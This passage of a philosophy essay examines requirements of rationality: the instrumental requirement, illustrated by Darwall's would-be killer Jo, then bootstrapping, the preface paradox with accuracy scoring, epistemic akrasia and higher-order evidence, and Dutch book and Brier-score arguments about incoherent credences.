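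Fogal's theory may even count against Huck. Fogal suggests measuring the pressure from a set of attitudes by how much justification they would provide if they were fully justified. If Huck were fully justified in believing that property rights outweigh loyalty, and that he therefore ought to turn Jim in, he would presumably be justified in intending to do it. Fogal also leaves open whether all-things-considered judgements have a special force that silences competing pressures. If they do, that would count against Huck too. Much therefore depends on whether Huck can consistently believe both that Jim is a full person and that Miss Watson owns him. If he can't, his beliefs could not all be justified together, and there may be no overall verdict, as with Tom. If he is also much more confident that Jim is a person than that anyone could own him, the pressure would favour giving up the belief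 about ownership, and with it the judgement that he ought to turn Jim in.

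## The killer who intends the means to his end

Enkrasia, the requirement that Huck violates, connects a person's intentions with her beliefs about what she ought to do. The instrumental requirement, to intend the means to one's ends, applies even to someone who doesn't care what she ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible. She believes that the most violent way is with a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational in this respect, and she could fix this by deciding to use a cleaver.

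### The four clauses

Broome states the instrumental requirement in four clauses. Applied to Jo, rationality requires that, if

1. she intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, and
2. she believes that if she did not use a cleaver, she would for that reason fail to kill him in the most violent way possible, and
3. she believes that if she did not now intend to use a cleaver, she would for that reason not use one, then
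4. she intends to use a cleaver.

Philosophers commonly restrict the requirement to means that a person believes are strictly necessary. Broome's second clause is looser because people seldom believe that any means is strictly necessary. Someone who intends to visit Venice may think that she won't get there unless she buys a ticket, without thinking that buying one is the only conceivable way to get there.

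As with enkrasia, the third clause limits the requirement to what Jo thinks is up to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do it without causing pain. She need not intend to cause the pain, since she expects to remove the tooth whether or not she intends it. But she would be irrational not to intend to use her instruments. The word "now" matters too. A new doctoral student may know that she must submit final paperwork to get her degree, but she need not intend to submit it yet if she trusts that she will when the time comes. Likewise, if Jo has planned the murder for next year and expects to settle on the cleaver by then, she does not violate the requirement.

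A further doubt concerns beliefs that are less than certain. Suppose you believe you will arrive on time only if you steal your neighbour's car, which you are unwilling to do, but you think there is a very small chance of making it by bike. Some philosophers think you may rationally intend to arrive on time anyway. The encyclopedia suggests that arriving on time might be your goal and not something you intend, which would save the requirement. From here on, assume that Jo is certain about the cleaver.

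### Taking up the cleaver or sparing Jay

Jo can satisfy the instrumental requirement either by intending to use a cleaver or by giving up her plan to kill Jay in the most violent way, and the requirement does not favour one change over the other. (She could also stop believing that a cleaver is the most violent way, but her wish to be coherent is not evidence that the belief is false.) Either change makes her more rational in one respect. If nothing else in her mind changes, it also makes her more rational overall, by Broome's test of inclusion.

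Jay lives if Jo gives up the idea of killing him, but he is in more danger than before if she settles on the cleaver. Her incoherence gave him some protection, because a would-be murderer who hasn't chosen the necessary weapon is less likely to succeed.

Reasoning could easily lead Jo to the worse change. In Broome's example, you reason that you will visit Venice, that buying a ticket is a means to this, and that buying one is up to you, so you will buy a ticket. If Jo reasons the same way from her intention to kill Jay, she concludes that she will use a cleaver. Broome accepts that people can reason just as well from bad intentions as from good ones, since correct reasoning follows the same rules whatever the premises. To arrive at the better change, Jo would have to reconsider whether to kill Jay, but this pattern of reasoning starts from her intention to kill him.

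Intending the means can also make a person less coherent as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who intends, out of habit, to have a smoke. If he then intends to light up, he becomes what the encyclopedia calls locally coherent, because his intentions for the means and the end now fit together. But he might not intend to light up if he were globally coherent. Suppose he also believes he ought not to light up and has so far intended not to. If he switches to intending to light up, he satisfies Broome's instrumental requirement but violates enkrasia, so whether he becomes more rational overall depends on which requirement matters more. He would satisfy both by giving up his intention to smoke.

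Jo need not have any such conflict. She is more like the madman in another of the encyclopedia's examples, whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows he must press a certain button to do it. If he intends to press the button, he may be both locally and globally coherent. A theory on which people's reasons depend on their desires would imply that he ought to intend to press it. Most of us would say that starting a nuclear war is not worth doing, however well it fits his other attitudes.

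### Bootstrapping

Darwall uses his example to resist an argument that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. It is irrational not to intend what you believe to be the means to your ends.
2. So if you don't intend the means, you are failing to respond to your reasons.
3. So your reasons depend strongly on your ends.

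If this were right, Jo would have a strong reason to use a cleaver merely because she has decided to kill Jay as violently as possible. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when a person gives herself a reason just by adopting an attitude, however immoral or unreasonable. Broome points out that bootstrapping would be absurd for beliefs. If believing something gave you reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would support itself, since every proposition follows from itself.

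Darwall denies that the second step follows from the first. Jo's fault is that her attitudes don't cohere, and we can't infer from this what she has reason to do. On his view the instrumental requirement is a separate standard, so we can call her irrational without recommending that she use the cleaver.

The worry returns if we assume that people always have some reason to do what rationality requires. If the instrumental requirement has narrow scope, rationality requires Jo to intend to use a cleaver, so she has a reason to intend it. If it has wide scope, as Broome thinks, she has at most a reason to avoid having the end and the belief without the intention, and she can do that by sparing Jay. The wide-scope requirement, together with her end and her belief, would require her to form the intention only if we added a further principle, factual detachment, which many philosophers reject.

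Joseph Raz argues that even the wide reading leads to bootstrapping. He holds, roughly, that if you have a reason to achieve something, you have a reason to do anything that would help. So if Jo has a reason to avoid the combination, she has a reason to form the intention to use a cleaver, because that would be a highly effective way to avoid it. The principle has odd results elsewhere. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality, someone has a reason to relieve his hunger. Killing himself would relieve it, but it sounds wrong to say that this gives him any reason to kill himself. Defenders of such principles answer that he does have a reason, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because other reasons vastly outweigh it. If they are right, they can say the same about Jo's reason to use the cleaver. Raz's conclusion would then be less alarming than that of the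 original argument, on which she had a strong reason.

Kieran Setiya's version needs only the weaker principle that reasons for an end are also reasons for the *necessary* means. Suppose Jo is psychologically unable to give up either her plan or her belief about cleavers. Then forming the intention is her only way to satisfy the requirement, so if she has a reason to satisfy it, she has a reason to form the intention. Broome rejects this principle as well, because it too has awkward consequences. If a college could improve its policy only by killing an old don who resists every change, the principle would give its members some reason to kill him. Michael Bratman has a different answer to Setiya. He thinks we have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing ourselves, and that we no longer have this reason when we cannot change the attitudes in question.

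### Broome's search for a reason to be rational

These replies show how Jo could have a reason to be coherent without having a reason to use a cleaver. They do not show that she has any reason to be coherent. Broome treats this as a substantive question, which the meaning of "rational" does not settle. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, distinguishes three answers:

- weak normativity: whenever rationality requires something of you, there is some reason for you to do it;
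- medium normativity: the fact that rationality requires it is itself a reason, though other reasons may outweigh it;
- strong normativity: that fact is enough to make it the case that you ought to do it.

Broome is inclined to believe the medium claim, but he can't find a good argument even for the weak one. He looks first at what we gain by satisfying each requirement. Often we gain something, but not always, because an ordinary mistake is enough to make a requirement lead us astray. Suppose you believe that you ought not to sell your car, when in fact you ought to. If you satisfy enkrasia, you will intend to keep the car and probably fail to do what you ought to do.

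He then considers the rational faculty, the bundle of dispositions and abilities that causes us to satisfy many of the requirements. It seems plausible that we ought to have this faculty, because it is part of our best means of achieving much of what we ought to achieve. This would not be plausible in a world where people did better by believing whatever came into their heads. But even if we ought to have the faculty, it doesn't follow that we have a reason to satisfy each requirement it leads us to satisfy. For example, if you ought to take a drug for a serious disease, and the drug makes you unsteady on your feet, you don't thereby have a reason to be unsteady.

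Broome also asks whether we ought to be *fully* rational. If so, we might have a reason to satisfy each requirement, because nobody can be fully rational without satisfying them all. But full rationality is psychologically impossible for us. If we may consider impossible states, some would serve us better than full rationality, such as satisfying every requirement except enkrasia about the car.

Still, when we call Jo irrational for not intending to use the cleaver, we seem to be criticizing her. Broome can explain this without supposing that she has a reason to satisfy the requirement. Her failure is evidence that her rational faculty is defective, and she plausibly ought to have a good one. Similarly, a getaway car's failure to start is evidence of an engine fault, even if we are glad that the robbers are stranded.

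Fink, in *The Ladder of Rationality*, finds Broome's arguments convincing but thinks they leave a problem. If what we ought to believe, intend and do depends entirely on our reasons, and we have no argument that requirements of rationality give us reasons or even indicate them, it is unclear why we should care about those requirements. Benjamin Kiesewetter goes further and, according to a review in *Mind* of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, finds it obscure what it even means to posit requirements that we need have no reason to follow. Broome can reply that fashion and Catholicism prescribe things to people whether or not they have reason to comply. But someone who ignores fashion doesn't thereby go wrong in the way Jo seems to, so the comparison doesn't fully answer Kiesewetter.

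### Whether there are requirements of coherence at all

Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that we have no general reason to do what rationality requires. Other philosophers have proposed reasons, such as that coherence might be necessary for being an agent or for being interpretable by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two recurring objections to such proposals: it is doubtful that every lapse in coherence endangers the good in question, and that everyone always has a reason to pursue that good. Jo's lapse over the cleaver, for example, hardly stops her from being an agent. Some philosophers hold instead that we have a basic reason to be coherent, which needs no further justification. Kolodny thinks it would be fetishistic to pursue coherence for its own sake. He also doubts that such a reason could play any part in deliberation, since people normally form beliefs because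 of the evidence, not because the beliefs would match others they hold.

Kolodny explains the apparent authority of rationality by what people believe about their reasons. On his account, rationality requires you to have an attitude when you believe you have conclusive reason to have it. It then seems to you that your reasons require the attitude, even if your belief about them is false. Jason Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. One difficulty is that we also criticize other people as irrational, and their beliefs about their reasons don't explain why the criticism seems serious to us. Another is that Jo may have no beliefs at all about what she has reason to do, and she would still be incoherent.

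Kolodny later denied that there are any requirements of coherence as such. He suggested that if people believed and intended what their reasons require, their attitudes would cohere as a by-product, so we don't need separate requirements to explain why incoherence seems bad. On this view, Jo's mistake is presumably intending to kill Jay.

Kiesewetter and Errol Lord also start from reasons, but they keep incoherence as a distinct kind of failure. Kiesewetter counts a person as structurally irrational if her combination of attitudes guarantees, whatever her situation, that at least one of them is not properly supported by her reasons. Contradictory beliefs are the clearest example, since no evidence could adequately support both. We can therefore know that someone with contradictory beliefs has made a mistake without knowing which belief is at fault. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*,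 Kurt Sylvan reads Kiesewetter and Lord as denying that any requirements of coherence are *fundamental*.

This makes Jo's two options much less alike. At the start, she has an intention to kill that her reasons do not support, but she is right not to intend to use a cleaver. If she forms that second intention, her attitudes no longer guarantee a mistake, but she has made two mistakes instead of one. If she drops her plan instead, she corrects her original mistake. If reasons are what ultimately matter, it is hard to see why removing the guarantee should count in her favour when she does it by adding a second bad intention.

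### Ends that are permitted but not required

The most common objection to deriving coherence from reasons concerns ends that we may either pursue or leave alone. The encyclopedia gives an ordinary example. Your reasons permit but do not require you to go to the supermarket, and your evidence shows that you can get there only by bike. So your reasons also permit but do not require you to get on your bike. You intend to go to the supermarket and believe that you must get on your bike to do so, but you don't intend to get on it. The intention, the belief and the lack of a second intention each seem acceptable on their own, but together they are incoherent. So the incoherence doesn't guarantee that you have failed to respond to any reason.

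Broome uses a trip to Paris to make the same point against Kolodny. Neither your reasons for going nor your reasons for staying outweigh the other, so you may intend to go and you may intend not to. Having both intentions might even be useful, because you would prepare for both outcomes. If you had both intentions, you would be responding correctly to your reasons, but you would not be fully rational. Kolodny responds that people with contradictory intentions can still be fully rational, a reply Broome calls "a desperate expedient."

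Kolodny and Lord have both suggested another reply, which is that adopting an end can change your reasons. Once you intend to go to the supermarket, you are required to intend to get on your bike, although you were only permitted to before. This would explain the incoherence, but it looks like bootstrapping again. They would need to explain why the shopper's intention creates a reason and Jo's doesn't. They could say that only permissible ends create reasons, which would exclude Jo's. But Jo's attitudes clash in exactly the same way as the shopper's, so it would be strange if the two clashes needed different explanations.

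Kiesewetter instead argues that if you keep an intention you won't carry out, you risk wasting resources on it, so you have a reason either to take the means or to give up the end. This reason doesn't favour the cleaver, an advantage over the previous reply. The argument works well for a shopper who has already written a list and cleared the afternoon. It is less convincing for an intention that takes almost no resources to keep, and in Broome's Paris case the contradictory intentions are supposed to be helpful on balance.

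Broome also has a reply to Kolodny that does not depend on permitted ends. To respond correctly to our reasons, we often have to work out the means to something and come to intend them, and this takes reasoning. Whether we reason correctly depends on principles of rationality, which are the same whether our premises are good or bad. So even if responding correctly to our reasons always made us coherent, we could still be relying on coherence to respond correctly.

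Worsnip, who holds that neither kind of rationality reduces to the other, can easily account for the shopper, who is simply incoherent, but he has to explain what happens when coherence and reasons conflict. The wide-scope reading helps because it says that coherence requires Jo to change something, without specifying what. Her reasons support changing her mind about killing Jay, so she can satisfy both by doing that. Worsnip also argues that we have reasons of a suitable kind to be coherent, though Kiesewetter, among others, has criticized that argument.

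Worsnip also suggests that attitudes are incoherent when it is hard to keep them all while fully aware of having them, because part of having such attitudes is being disposed to revise them in that situation. Suppose Jo knows that she isn't going to choose the cleaver, and feels no inclination to choose it or to reconsider. On this view, perhaps she doesn't really *intend* to kill Jay in the most violent way and only likes to imagine it, in which case she violates no requirement.

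### The demon who demands contradictory beliefs

Becoming coherent can make Jo act worse. In the converse case, Broome's demon will destroy the world unless you hold contradictory beliefs, so you may have to become less rational to do what your reasons require.

Broome uses this case against the otherwise attractive proposal that everyone has *structural reasons*, such as reasons not to hold contradictory beliefs and to intend the means to her ends, and that being rational consists in responding correctly to them. Broome objects that responding correctly to reasons means doing what they require when taken together. A structural reason can be outweighed, and the threat of the world ending would surely outweigh it. But the ban on contradictory beliefs is strict. Anyone who violates it is less than fully rational, however good the cause, so reasons that can be outweighed can't explain the ban.

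Defenders of the reasons view can deny that the demon gives you a reason to *believe* anything. The threat has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true, and many philosophers think that only considerations connected with an attitude's correctness are reasons for it. Defenders could then say that you have excellent reason to *make* yourself hold contradictory beliefs, but no reason to hold them, so someone who responded correctly to her reasons for belief would still be consistent. But this reply is awkward for anyone who believes in structural reasons, because the fact that a belief would fit with your other beliefs doesn't show that it is true either. If we dismiss the demon's threat as the wrong kind of reason, we should probably dismiss structural reasons too.

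Suppose that taking a pill will save the world and then give you contradictory beliefs, and you rightly believe that you ought to take it. If you intend to take it, you satisfy enkrasia, and your beliefs may still be consistent at that point. Refusing the pill while believing that you ought to take it would be akratic. So you can be fully rational when you swallow the pill and stop being fully rational only when it gives you contradictory beliefs.

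## The author who believes that her book contains an error

Only a demon could give someone a good reason to hold contradictory beliefs, but people can end up with inconsistent beliefs just by paying attention to their evidence. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes a writer who believes every claim in her latest book. Readers have found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes that this one contains at least one false claim, and says so in the preface. If every claim in the book is true, the preface is wrong, so her beliefs can't all be true. She can see this, yet she seems perfectly sensible.

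Makinson tentatively suggests that each of the author's beliefs is rational but that the set of them is not. To have a rational set, she would have to change some of her beliefs, an implication he calls "perhaps unwelcome." He does not say which ones she should change.

### What consistency would cost her

If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 95.1 per cent. The author's beliefs can be scored by adding one point for each true belief, subtracting one for each false belief, and giving nothing where she has no opinion. Each claim she believes then adds 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 to her expected score, and the belief that the book contains an error adds 0.951 − 0.049 = 0.902.

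| What she believes | Consistent? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 claims, and that the book contains an error | no | 294.9 |
| All 300 claims, with no view on errors | yes | 294.0 |
| 299 of the claims, and that the book contains an error | yes | 293.9 |
| All 300 claims, and that the book is flawless | yes | 293.1 |
| None of the claims, but that the book contains an error | yes | 0.9 |

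Every way of becoming consistent listed in the table lowers her expected score. Most of the losses are small, but suspending judgement on a single claim could lead to a further loss. She would still believe that the book contains an error and that the other 299 claims are true, which together imply that the remaining claim is false. If she drew this conclusion, she would disbelieve a claim that is 99 per cent likely to be true, and her expected score would fall to 292.9.

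These results depend partly on how bad it is to believe something false. Suppose a false belief loses *w* points instead of one. Believing something then raises the expected score only if its probability is above *w*/(1 + *w*). The 300 claims pass this test as long as *w* is below 99, but the belief in an error fails it once *w* is above about 19.4. An author cautious enough to set *w* between these values would therefore do best to believe her claims and have no view on whether the book contains an error, which is consistent. But with 459 claims or more, an error is more than 99 per cent likely, so any threshold high enough to exclude the belief in an error would also exclude the claims.

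The independence of the claims also matters. If the 300 claims were either all true or all false, the chance of an error would be only 1 per cent, and the author would have no good reason to predict one. In the version in *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015), the author has more direct evidence, because every previous book on her subject has turned out to contain false claims.

The inconsistent author gives up the chance of being right about everything, which is 4.9 per cent for an author who believes that her book is flawless. But someone who cares about having mostly true beliefs would hardly give up a belief that is probably true for that chance.

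### Is consistency a requirement?

Broome doubts that rationality forbids all inconsistent beliefs. Unless you are very complacent, you believe that some of your beliefs are false, and he thinks forbidding this would be implausibly demanding. His requirements do forbid believing both a proposition and its negation, but the author can believe that her book contains an error without doing this.

If the author inferred from her 300 claims that the whole book is true, she would believe both that it contains an error and that it doesn't, which would violate the requirement not to believe both a claim and its negation. The inference is logically valid, but each claim she adds lowers the probability of the whole, and the first 69 claims together are already slightly more likely to include an error than not. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes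 that this way of combining conclusions is unreliable. He also accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looks for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them. In 1965, he had thought that the author would have to change her beliefs to have a rational set.

She also seems coherent by Worsnip's test, which counts attitudes as incoherent if people find it hard to keep them when fully aware of them. Authors admit in print that their books contain errors and feel no pressure to retract anything. This may be partly because nobody can keep 300 claims in mind at once. If the book made only three claims, it would be much harder to believe all three while also believing that one of them was false. But the evidence would not support believing all of this either, since three claims that are each 99 per cent likely have about a 97 per cent chance of all being true.

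We could instead keep consistency as a requirement and say that the author faces a real conflict between being consistent and believing what her evidence supports. She would then violate a requirement whatever she did. Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, takes seriously the idea that such situations exist, although his examples are different.

The choice between these readings affects what we can learn from the case about being more rational overall. Suppose the author comes to believe that her book is flawless, and nothing else changes. If consistency is a requirement, her case is like one in which Tom makes his beliefs about Superman consistent by concluding that he can fly. She is then more rational if only structural requirements count, but if respect for the evidence counts too, she may well be less rational overall, since her new belief has only a 4.9 per cent chance of being true.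 If rationality requires respect for the evidence but not consistency, her new belief makes her less rational and doesn't satisfy any further requirement.

Broome's list of requirements doesn't include consistency or respect for the evidence, so on his view the change might make no difference to how rational she is. That is hard to accept, though he could add that an author who knows how likely errors are will probably also believe she ought not to think her book flawless.

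### A weaker test based on accuracy

If consistency is not a requirement, we need another explanation of what is wrong with believing both that the shop is open and that it is closed. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson describes joint work with Kenny Easwaran that evaluates beliefs by their accuracy. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)*, he reports that accuracy and dominance are enough to yield a coherence requirement. One set of beliefs dominates another if it is at least as accurate in every possible case and more accurate in at least one.

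With the scores used above, no other set of opinions on the same questions dominates the author's beliefs. For example, if she believed instead that her book was flawless, she would score two points more if it was and two points less if it wasn't. Each of her beliefs is more likely to be true than false, so dropping or reversing any of them would lower her expected score. A set that dominated hers would do at least as well in every possible case, so its expected score could not be lower.

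By contrast, someone who believes a proposition and its negation always has one true belief and one false one. If the penalty for a false belief is even slightly larger than the reward for a true one, she is certain to lose points and would do better to have no opinion. Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself can't. At most two of these beliefs are true, so he is certain to lose points only if the penalty is more than twice the reward. At most 300 of the author's 301 beliefs are true, so for her the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the reward. By this measure, an inconsistency is worse the fewer beliefs it takes to produce it.

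Daoust (2020) presents arguments from accuracy and dominance as a recent strategy for answering Kolodny, who says that we have no reason to be consistent because a perfectly consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. Consistent beliefs can indeed all be false, but a dominance argument can still show that certain combinations of beliefs are worse than some alternative however things turn out. The book's author does not hold such a combination, so a dominance argument gives her no reason to become consistent.

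### Evidence that is misleading about itself

The author's evidence supports a large number of beliefs that can't all be true. A person may also have evidence that supports a belief, along with misleading evidence that the first evidence doesn't support it. In *Rational Epistemic Akrasia*, Coates gives the example of Watson, who is learning detective work from Holmes. When Watson reaches a conclusion, Holmes tells him whether it is rational but not whether it is true. Holmes may call a conclusion irrational even when he agrees with it, because Watson could have reached it by bad reasoning. One day Watson correctly infers from strong evidence that the butler is guilty. Holmes makes a rare mistake and tells him that his conclusion is irrational. Watson has good reason to trust Holmes, so he believes him, but he still believes that the butler did it.

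Watson is epistemically akratic, since he has a belief that he considers irrational. Coates argues that both of Watson's beliefs are still rational, because he has sufficient evidence for each. Holmes's remark is not evidence that the butler is innocent.

One might object that the remark still defeats Watson's belief by making an otherwise rational belief irrational. Coates replies that if Holmes were right, the belief would already have been irrational, leaving nothing to defeat. The remark could therefore be a defeater only if it were false, which he finds very peculiar. This reply is ingenious but not decisive, because an expert has told Watson that he reasoned badly. Whether or not the expert is right, it is hard to see how Watson can keep relying on that reasoning.

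The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the same tension with the case of Aisha, who has strong evidence that she has enough gas to reach Hawaii but may be suffering from a lack of oxygen. A lack of oxygen has nothing to do with how much gas she has, but it still seems unreasonable for her to remain as confident as she was that she can get there.

Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, states the general problem as a conflict among four claims:

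1. Evidentialism: a belief is rational if and only if it fits the person's evidence.
2. Evidence can be radically misleading about what it supports.
3. If claims 1 and 2 are true, it can be rational to believe *p* while believing that it is irrational to believe *p*.
4. This combination is never rational.

She rejects claim 4. She argues that giving up evidentialism would not help much, because almost any theory that sometimes permits false beliefs will sometimes permit a false belief about what the theory itself permits.

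Uncertainty about what is rational can lead to the same mismatch. In one of her examples, you count as believing *p* if your credence is at least 0.9. You are 90 per cent confident that the rational credence is 0.89 and 10 per cent confident that it is 0.99. If your credence should match the weighted average of these estimates, it should be (0.9 × 0.89) + (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.9. So you ought to believe *p*, although you believe that it is irrational to do so.

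### Bad dispositions or a conflict of standards

Lasonen-Aarnio still has to explain why akratic beliefs seem so bad, and she does so by looking at the dispositions they manifest. Suppose a lifeguard has a realistic illusion of someone drowning and believes it, but stays in her chair. Nobody needed saving, so she did not fail to save anyone. But she can't tell such illusions from real drownings, so she could hardly be disposed to ignore only the illusions. She is disposed to stay put when she thinks someone is drowning, and that makes her a bad lifeguard.

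On this account, Watson is in a similar position. His belief that his conclusion is irrational is false, so he makes no mistake about the butler by disregarding it. But the way he disregards it would also lead him to disregard such beliefs when they were true. A true belief of this kind gives a person a conclusive and easily recognised reason to change her mind, which Lasonen-Aarnio thinks is why ignoring it looks so much worse than misjudging a complicated body of evidence. Watson would still be open to criticism if he gave up his belief about the butler, because he would then be failing to respond to good evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that people in his situation may have no humanly feasible way to respond correctly to their evidence without also manifesting a bad disposition.

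Worsnip agrees that a person's evidence can support both beliefs, but he still holds that coherence forbids having both. On his view, what the evidence supports and what coherence requires are separate standards, and misleading evidence can make them conflict. Silva (2018), in *Can Worsnip's Strategy Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Apparent Evidence?*, notes that this approach is appealing because other solutions seem to require rejecting some intuitive principle. If Worsnip is right, the case is also a problem for Kiesewetter's account, on which an incoherent person has always failed to respond correctly to her reasons.

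Worsnip defends the ban by arguing that akratic beliefs don't survive serious reflection. To believe something is to take it to be true, and it is hard to make sense of doing that while thinking the available information is against it. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that we can usually make sense of the combination by adding details. For example, the person might not realise that she believes *p*, or she might accept a false theory on which her reasons sometimes require her to believe against her evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio also finds it surprising that someone could respond perfectly to her reasons and still be irrational. When a person's beliefs fit her evidence, she says, the person never violates familiar requirements such as the ban on contradictory beliefs. The preface case doesn't undermine this point, because the author's evidence supports an inconsistent set of beliefs but never both a proposition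 and its negation.

On Worsnip's view, then, Watson would satisfy a genuine requirement by dropping his belief about the butler, but he would no longer believe what his evidence supports. We would have to weigh coherence against evidence to decide whether he was more rational overall. Lasonen-Aarnio denies that there is such a requirement, so on her view Watson would be giving up a well-supported belief without satisfying one, although he would also stop manifesting a bad disposition.

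### Defending the ban on mismatched beliefs

In *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, Grajner and Schmidt try to show that akratic people do contradict themselves. In their example, Bianca is abseiling down a mountain in the Himalayas. She has checked her preparations several times and believes that she made no mistake. Her partner Carlotta then tells her that she seems confused, probably because of the altitude, and may have missed something. Bianca comes to believe that her evidence may not support her belief.

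Grajner and Schmidt distinguish having good evidence for a belief from believing something *because of* that evidence. Someone who draws conclusions at random may happen to reach one that her evidence supports, but her belief is not justified. To be justified, she has to appreciate the force of the evidence. They argue that in adults who can think about evidence, this appreciation involves believing that the evidence is sufficient. The person need not have this belief consciously in mind, just as you can believe that the square root of 256 is 16 without thinking about it. So if Bianca is justified in believing that she made no mistake, she also believes that her evidence supports this. If she comes to believe outright that her evidence does *not* support it, then, unlike the author of the book, she violates the ban on contradictory beliefs, which nearly everyone accepts.

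The argument depends on whether appreciating evidence has to involve a belief about it. Coates imagines Watson saying that he knows his reasons are not good ones and then giving excellent reasons. Watson seems to respond to the evidence without believing that it is sufficient. Grajner and Schmidt can reply that if he has lost that belief, he no longer holds his conclusion in the right way, so it is no longer justified and he is not rationally akratic. This reply will not convince someone who thinks that people can respond well to evidence without judging it, as Huck responds to Jim's humanity without endorsing his own response. The argument also doesn't apply to everyone with mismatched beliefs. Grajner and Schmidt concede that we may not want to call people irrational if they are confused about the concepts involved or unable to bring the two beliefs together.

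They also argue that irrational beliefs are impermissible, that rational beliefs must meet coherence requirements as well as fit the evidence, and that akratic beliefs are incoherent. But Lasonen-Aarnio denies that coherence requires anything of this kind, so this argument is unlikely to persuade her.

### When akratic beliefs make sense

Christensen thinks that akratic beliefs are often, but not always, irrational. Anya, a medical resident, is confident she has worked out the right dose for a patient. She then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours, and she knows she often miscalculates doses when tired. If she remains confident while admitting that her confidence is probably irrational, something has clearly gone wrong.

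Another case for comparison is Chitra, a philosophy student. Her professors, who are recognised experts, have persuaded her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They agree that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but deny that such beliefs are rational. Their theory is false, but Chitra has good evidence for it. At lunch she is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as all her previous sandwiches have, and she thinks this confidence is irrational.

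Christensen explains the difference by asking whether irrationality is a sign of inaccuracy. Anya's evidence that she reasoned badly is also evidence that she may have the dose wrong, while Chitra's evidence about rationality gives her no reason to worry about her lunch. By this standard, Watson looks more like Anya. If his reasoning was faulty, he has lost his grounds for thinking the butler is guilty, even though Holmes's remark is not evidence that the butler is innocent.

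Christensen allows that Chitra may fall short of perfect rationality, perhaps because her theory of rationality is false. But he attributes any fault to the theory itself, not to its combination with her belief that the sandwich will nourish her. If she gave up that belief, she would no longer be akratic, but she would still have the false theory and would also be ignoring overwhelming evidence about bread. He concludes that her akratic beliefs are more rational than any set that would avoid akrasia. So if the ban on mismatched beliefs is a genuine requirement, Chitra could meet it by giving up her belief about the sandwich, but she would then be less rational overall.

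## The forecaster whose probabilities do not add up

It was hard to say whether Chitra or the book's author would become more rational by giving up a belief, because we had no common scale for coherence and evidence. Credences make some of these comparisons easier, since we can calculate how far they are from coherence and from the truth. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.5 that it won't. The axioms of probability require these to add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. She can fix this by changing either credence or both, and some of these repairs are much better than others.

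### Two bets on the weather

The traditional argument against credences like hers is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable by a person's own credences, that together lose her money whatever happens. The argument treats a credence as a fair price, so a credence of 0.6 in rain makes $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. A bookmaker can therefore sell the forecaster two bets:

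- for $0.60, a bet that pays $1 if it rains;
- for $0.50, a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't.

She pays $1.10 and gets back $1 in either case. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the bets from her instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, each bet in such a set has an expected value of zero by the person's own credences, but together the bets guarantee a loss. The argument's conclusion is that people ought to satisfy the axioms.

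The forecaster could refuse to gamble, or see what the bookmaker is doing and decline the second bet. Some versions of the argument assume that she will accept both bets, but others require only that her credences make both acceptable. Even if she never meets a bookmaker, her credences imply that $1.10 is a fair price for a pair of bets that is certain to pay $1.

The Dutch book shows that the total is wrong, but not which credence is wrong. She would avoid it with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, or even 0.01 and 0.99.

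### Comparing repairs by accuracy

The Brier score measures how far credences are from the truth. We count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between each credence and that value, and add the squares. A lower score means the credences are more accurate. If it rains, the forecaster scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41. If it doesn't, she scores (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.61.

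| Credence in rain, in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't | Expected score if the chance of rain is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 (at the start) | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.485 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

If she takes 0.05 off each credence, she becomes slightly more accurate whether or not it rains. The new credences dominate the old ones, in the sense used for the author's beliefs. If she lowers only her credence in rain, to 0.5, she also becomes coherent, but she is less accurate if it rains. If the chance of rain is 0.6, this second change makes her less accurate in expectation, raising her expected inaccuracy score from 0.49 to 0.50.

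The philosopher James Joyce showed that, for any reasonable measure of accuracy, every set of incoherent credences is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated. For the Brier score, we can see why by drawing the forecaster's credences as a point on a graph. The possible truths are the points (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain, and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from her point to the one that turns out to be true. If she moves to the line by the shortest route, she gets closer to every point on it, including both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, her score improves by 0.005 whether or not it rains.

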